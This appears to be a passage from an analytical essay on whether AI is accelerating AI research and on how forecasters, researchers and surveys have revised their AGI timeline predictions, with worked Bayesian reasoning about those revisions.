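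A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Some progress comes from bigger training runs and some from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

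rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate with the same compute therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12 times.

Suppose AI speeds up everything except judgement, which used to take a fraction *f* of researchers' time. Then their work as a whole can't speed up by a factor of more than 1/*f*. If the tenfold figure is right, either judgement took at most a tenth of their time or AI now helps with it too. This inference is fragile, because at the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the same simple model gives a labour gain of only about 2.6. Judgement could then have taken up to 39% of researchers' time without any help from AI.

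METR's estimate also concerns improvement on "well specified tasks", the kind of work that programs can check, and people may still have supplied the judgement. A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has the same limitation. It randomly assigned researchers to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster, which is easy to measure. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

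OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. Its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a very small share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, according to a Chinese news report on the post (龙, *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*). That share is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, because a decision to stop an experiment takes one sentence, while the experiment's code may take thousands of lines.

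### A growing chasm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they object that most tests of that possibility use tasks with easily verified results. Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy tasks instead. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

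This is good evidence that those agents could not do open-ended research, but a single round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models and harnesses, and the trend will be more informative.

Naam offers evidence of growth. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimates that the best models in September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

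The OpenAI report that gives the twelve-minute figure also has a better-looking result. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. An 80% standard is hard to meet on real work partly because some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. If 15% of tasks were like that, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80%. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this alone would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but it would not explain a factor of 133 or why the gap should widen.

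The results by type of task don't match the division between checkable work and judgement very well either. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A program can usually test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work must therefore come from difficulty or unfamiliar company software rather than a lack of judgement.

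### Level or slope

Supporters of scaling can reply that judgement is improving too, though it lags. They would expect a lag, since companies began with the subjects where rewards were easiest to produce. Suppose that in late 2026 a large gap between judgement and those subjects is 85% likely if scaling suffices and 95% likely if an ingredient is missing (these numbers and those below are invented). Observing the gap should then lower the probability that scaling suffices from 50% to 47%.

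The rate of improvement distinguishes the two hypotheses better, provided people measure it properly. Suppose the horizon is 8 hours for checkable work and 1 hour for open-ended work. If both double every four months, they will be 64 hours and 8 hours a year later. The gap will have grown from 7 hours to 56, but open-ended work will still be exactly one year behind. Scaling would produce this kind of growing gap. The missing-ingredient hypothesis gains support only if the lag itself gets longer, from one year to two and then three.

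Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October is evidence that the lag is lengthening, though it covers only four months at one company. The Remote Labor Index is evidence that the lag is not lengthening. The probability that the lag stays under a year until the end of 2028 in several kinds of open-ended work might be 60% if scaling suffices and 25% if an ingredient is missing. Someone who now gives a 50% chance that scaling suffices should then move to 71% if the lag stays under a year, and to 35% if it lengthens instead.

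Which tasks improve also matters. A rise on METR's design task is more likely to come from transfer than a rise on freelance projects, because companies have a commercial reason to train models on freelance projects and much less reason to train them to please the few people who evaluate AI for METR. So far, the rise on the design task consists of two labels a year apart. A longer series would be stronger evidence if METR mixed in designs by people and didn't tell the scorers which were which.

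### Why slow economic uptake says little

Some sceptics ask why, if AI is so capable, it hasn't replaced more workers. Kapoor and colleagues give a good answer, although they doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which will limit how quickly AI has effects. Even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will still take years.

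*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites electricity as a precedent. Electric motors were good enough long before factories benefited much from them. The benefits took decades because factories first had to rearrange their buildings and their work.

In a study of AI's effect on jobs, Anthropic lists legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checking among the reasons people use AI less than they could. For example, a language model could in theory speed up authorising prescription refills for pharmacies, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this. Checking is a particular obstacle for work that needs judgement. If an expert must spend two hours deciding whether a report is sound, an agent that writes it in five minutes saves less time than it seems to, even when the report is excellent.

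Slow uptake is therefore likely under both hypotheses. It becomes informative when the usual obstacles are absent and people have tried AI on the work. Patel, for example, was free to hand his podcast's editing to a model but still hired people. A few hundred cases like his, followed through several generations of models, would be better evidence about AI's judgement than national figures on how many firms use AI.

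## How forecasters and researchers have changed their minds

Many people who say they foresaw recent AI progress, or always knew it would stall, never gave a probability. A smaller group wrote down probabilities before the results came in, so anyone can check how surprised they should have been. Some of them also recorded why they later changed their minds. Those reasons matter because someone can revise their view of how fast AI is improving without revising their view of whether current methods are enough to reach general intelligence.

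### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the second figure was so high. A Google model scored 50.3% on the day of the first deadline. On MMLU, another of the four benchmarks, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% chance.

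The prizes were small, but lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to a group with a strong record, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50% even by 2026. However, AI did worse than forecasters expected at recognising images altered to fool the model. The best score was 66.6%, and they had predicted 70.4%.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that both results were near the middle of his expected range. He had also predicted that MMLU scores would rise mainly because general models got bigger, not because anyone trained a model for the exam, and GPT-4 set the record that way. This is a small success for the scaling view, but a more convincing one than most because he named the cause in advance. The professional forecasters were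 again far too low on MMLU, despite their miss the year before.

In 2022, 169 people answered similar questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The table, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what later happened.

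| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These people were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high. Across all 38 questions graded so far, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. The Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about risks over the rest of the century, so a good record of forecasting test scores is weak evidence that someone's long-term views are right.

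### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%. That change doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.

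Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky had given this result a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so it favored Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 2. If no AI had reached gold, that would have favored Christiano's forecast by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. A forecaster who gives a surprising event a somewhat higher probability than others do loses little if it doesn't happen and gains more if it does.

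Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest of the six problems, and neither model did. He had said beforehand that a gold medal without that problem would shift his views in the same direction as solving it, but by less. He had also warned that the bet had little to do with "deep facts about intelligence", because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems. Both men already thought such a method would work eventually, so the medal was evidence about how soon it would.

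### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, a non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, overall, the measurable changes were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

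Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Some of that last rise may be because the August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench. Even a single item can have two grades, depending on which curve it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve but 0.66 times the pace of the one published by mistake.

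The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, and the scenario overestimated it, though by less than many critics had predicted. The grades are weak evidence about whether current methods are enough for general intelligence, because people on both sides expected scores and revenue to rise in 2025, and the scenario's most distinctive claims are about 2027.

### Surveys of experts

In a large 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved further, from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that asking for the same forecast in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first date moved. Both surveys asked the question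 the same way, so phrasing doesn't explain the change. But people whose answers depend so much on phrasing probably don't have a precise date in mind.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in its results can't come from different people answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from spring 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

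The panel's median date for AGI among experts is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is closer to 2057. The definition is also strict, requiring a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost.

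One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too low. When the survey opened in April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. On this question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with an eight-hour horizon by 2028 rather than 2030.

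### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Few people have revised their forecasts as often and as publicly as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleague Eli Lifland. The table gives the year by which each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from Lifland (2026), *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*.

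| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

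Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's contest. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 because of a new argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, though he thought the slowdown in pretraining had probably made him receptive to it. Lifland writes that he no longer remembers exactly why he later moved from 2050 to 2038, or from 2038 to 2035, so nobody can tell whether those 15 years of revision reflected a change in his views on the speed of progress or on the methods themselves.

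Other people also pushed back their AGI forecasts during 2025. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recalls that reasoning models made short timelines popular early in the year, but that by the second half people expected AGI even later than they had before those models appeared.

In April 2026 the project shifted its forecasts back towards earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when there would be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had thought. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, the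 lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so his impression of one model accounts for roughly a third of the change.

By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027. He was struck that estimates based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on company revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

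### A report that its readers thought unlikely

In November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's figures to calculate that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration that large by November.

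All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' probabilities that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

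They estimated the new date in several ways. Extending recent trends in straight lines or simple curves gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure gave February 2027. This last method assumes METR's central estimate is correct, despite its wide range.

A very surprising measurement should make people doubt the measurement as well as their old view. If METR would report a speed-up this large half the time when it is real, and a tenth of the time when the true figure is much lower (both rates are invented), the report should raise the prior of 4% to only about 17%. A more reliable measurement would justify a bigger change, but outsiders can't judge how reliable this one is without the redacted evidence.

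Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspects that many people were correcting an earlier mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. Christiano went further than most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

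In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. He also points out that most people with long timelines never denied that AI could automate AI research. Because other fields may need data that is slow to collect, they doubted that an excellent AI researcher would quickly become excellent at everything else, a question METR did not study.

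### Critics and people at laboratories

Patel has changed his forecast more than any other well-known critic. In mid-2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). After watching AI progress rapidly in subjects where a program can check the answer, he concluded that AI research would be next.

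Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls spending a year and a half arguing this, and he still thinks it is naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his estimate of how long the weakness will last once AI does the research.

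Chollet has changed his mind in a similar way. After reasoning models did well on his puzzles, he said in August 2025 that he had shortened his expected wait for AGI from about ten years to five, but his view of pretraining alone did not change.

Marcus has mostly reinterpreted new evidence, for example by counting models' use of code as a victory for symbolic AI. But he does make commitments that can count against him. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. At those stakes, Brundage should accept only if he is more than 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needs to be only 9% sure. The bet therefore reveals much more about Brundage's confidence at the time than about Marcus's.

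LeCun has not changed his mind. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build AI around models of the physical world. That decision is evidence of his confidence, but not of whether he is right. His main doubt about current methods is still about physical action, which new proofs and better code don't test.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who argued for long timelines in 2025, still holds that view. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. His predictions for 2027, which can be checked in a year, include AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

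Leaders of AI laboratories have mostly moved their AGI forecasts earlier. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". In earlier interviews he often said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, so his shorter forecast doesn't necessarily mean he thinks current methods are enough. Anthropic has predicted something close to AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance and criticised the prediction as imprecise, but credited the company for making one at all.

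Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed in 15 years. In 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated the estimate in 2023. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%. He will deserve a lot of credit if it arrives by then, although many people named dates in 2011 and some of those dates were bound to look accurate later.

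### Whether the next revision is predictable

A forecaster who expects to have a higher probability next month should raise it today. More exactly, a rational person's current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

probability now = (chance of the result × probability after it) + (chance of no result × probability without it)

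Christiano, for example, started at 25% for transformative AI by 2040, gave AI an 8% chance of winning the gold medal, and said a win would raise his estimate to 40%. The rule implies that if no AI won gold, his estimate should have fallen to (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92, or 23.7%. He could be 92% sure that his estimate would fall slightly, but the 8% chance of a much larger rise exactly offset this. A forecaster can therefore predict the likely direction of the next revision when the possible changes differ in size, but the expected change should still be zero.

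In a July 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski admitted to failing this test. He thought superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. He could therefore predict which way his view would shift if he knew whom he would talk to next. Either he should already have accounted for the arguments he was going to hear, or he was giving too much weight to the most recent ones.

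Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest a different fault, reacting too slowly. A forecaster moves only part of the way the evidence warrants, then moves further on much the same evidence. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Kokotajlo moved his earlier four times, later four times, and then earlier three times. If those 11 changes had come in random order, they would have formed three or fewer runs only about 3% of the time. This suggests gradual adjustment but doesn't prove it, because he announced changes when he had something to say, not on a fixed schedule.

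Median dates are also poorly suited to this test. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then about 13.5 years. If a year passes without AGI, the median wait is still about 13.5 years, so the median date moves back a year. A forecaster who is making no mistake can therefore move their median date back predictably, year after year. The rule applies properly to the probability of AGI by a fixed date.

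The same change in belief can also move one person's median much further than another's. The panel's experts put 25% of their probability for AGI between 2039 and 2050. If one of them became ten percentage points more confident of AGI by each of those years, that expert's median would move about four years earlier. In August, Kokotajlo put 40% of his probability for an Automated Coder between January and November 2027, so ten extra points would have moved his median by only two or three months. The two forecasts are for different milestones, but they show why a 13-year shift in a survey can reflect a smaller change in belief than it seems to.

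Forecasters who change their minds together may all be reacting to the same thing. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they regard this consistency as strengthening the signal. The methods are separate, but the people using them all saw ChatGPT. The overlap was greater in November 2026, when Patel, Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project and Cotra were all responding to the same METR assessment. Cotra also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with his essay. Their revisions are therefore closer to one shared piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

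Large swings in a forecast can also be a sign of overreaction. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as their uncertainty falls. For a probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. If someone's probability of AGI by 2030 went from 20% to 35% and back to 15% during 2025, the movement would be 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625, while uncertainty would have fallen by only 0.0325. A single swing of this size may be reasonable, since evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. But if most forecasters swing this much year after year, they are giving too much weight to each new result.

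### Speed and sufficiency

Forecasters can shorten their timelines a lot without changing their minds about current methods. For example, a hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that scaling suffices. They give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance if it does and a 10% chance if an ingredient is missing, for an overall probability of 25%. They then learn that AI is making AI research much faster. They now expect any missing idea to be found sooner, and they raise the two figures to 70% and 30%. Their probability of AGI by 2030 doubles to 50%, while their probability that scaling suffices stays at 50%.

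Patel's revision and many of the others from November look much like this one. The acceleration may still be slight evidence for scaling, because AI research is difficult and current models are evidently good at parts of it. But a critic who had always accepted that models could succeed at well-specified tasks would not have found the acceleration very surprising.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. That acceleration depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one without more computing power. Someone could accept both conclusions and still hold the missing-ingredient hypothesis, because an automated researcher might find the ingredient.
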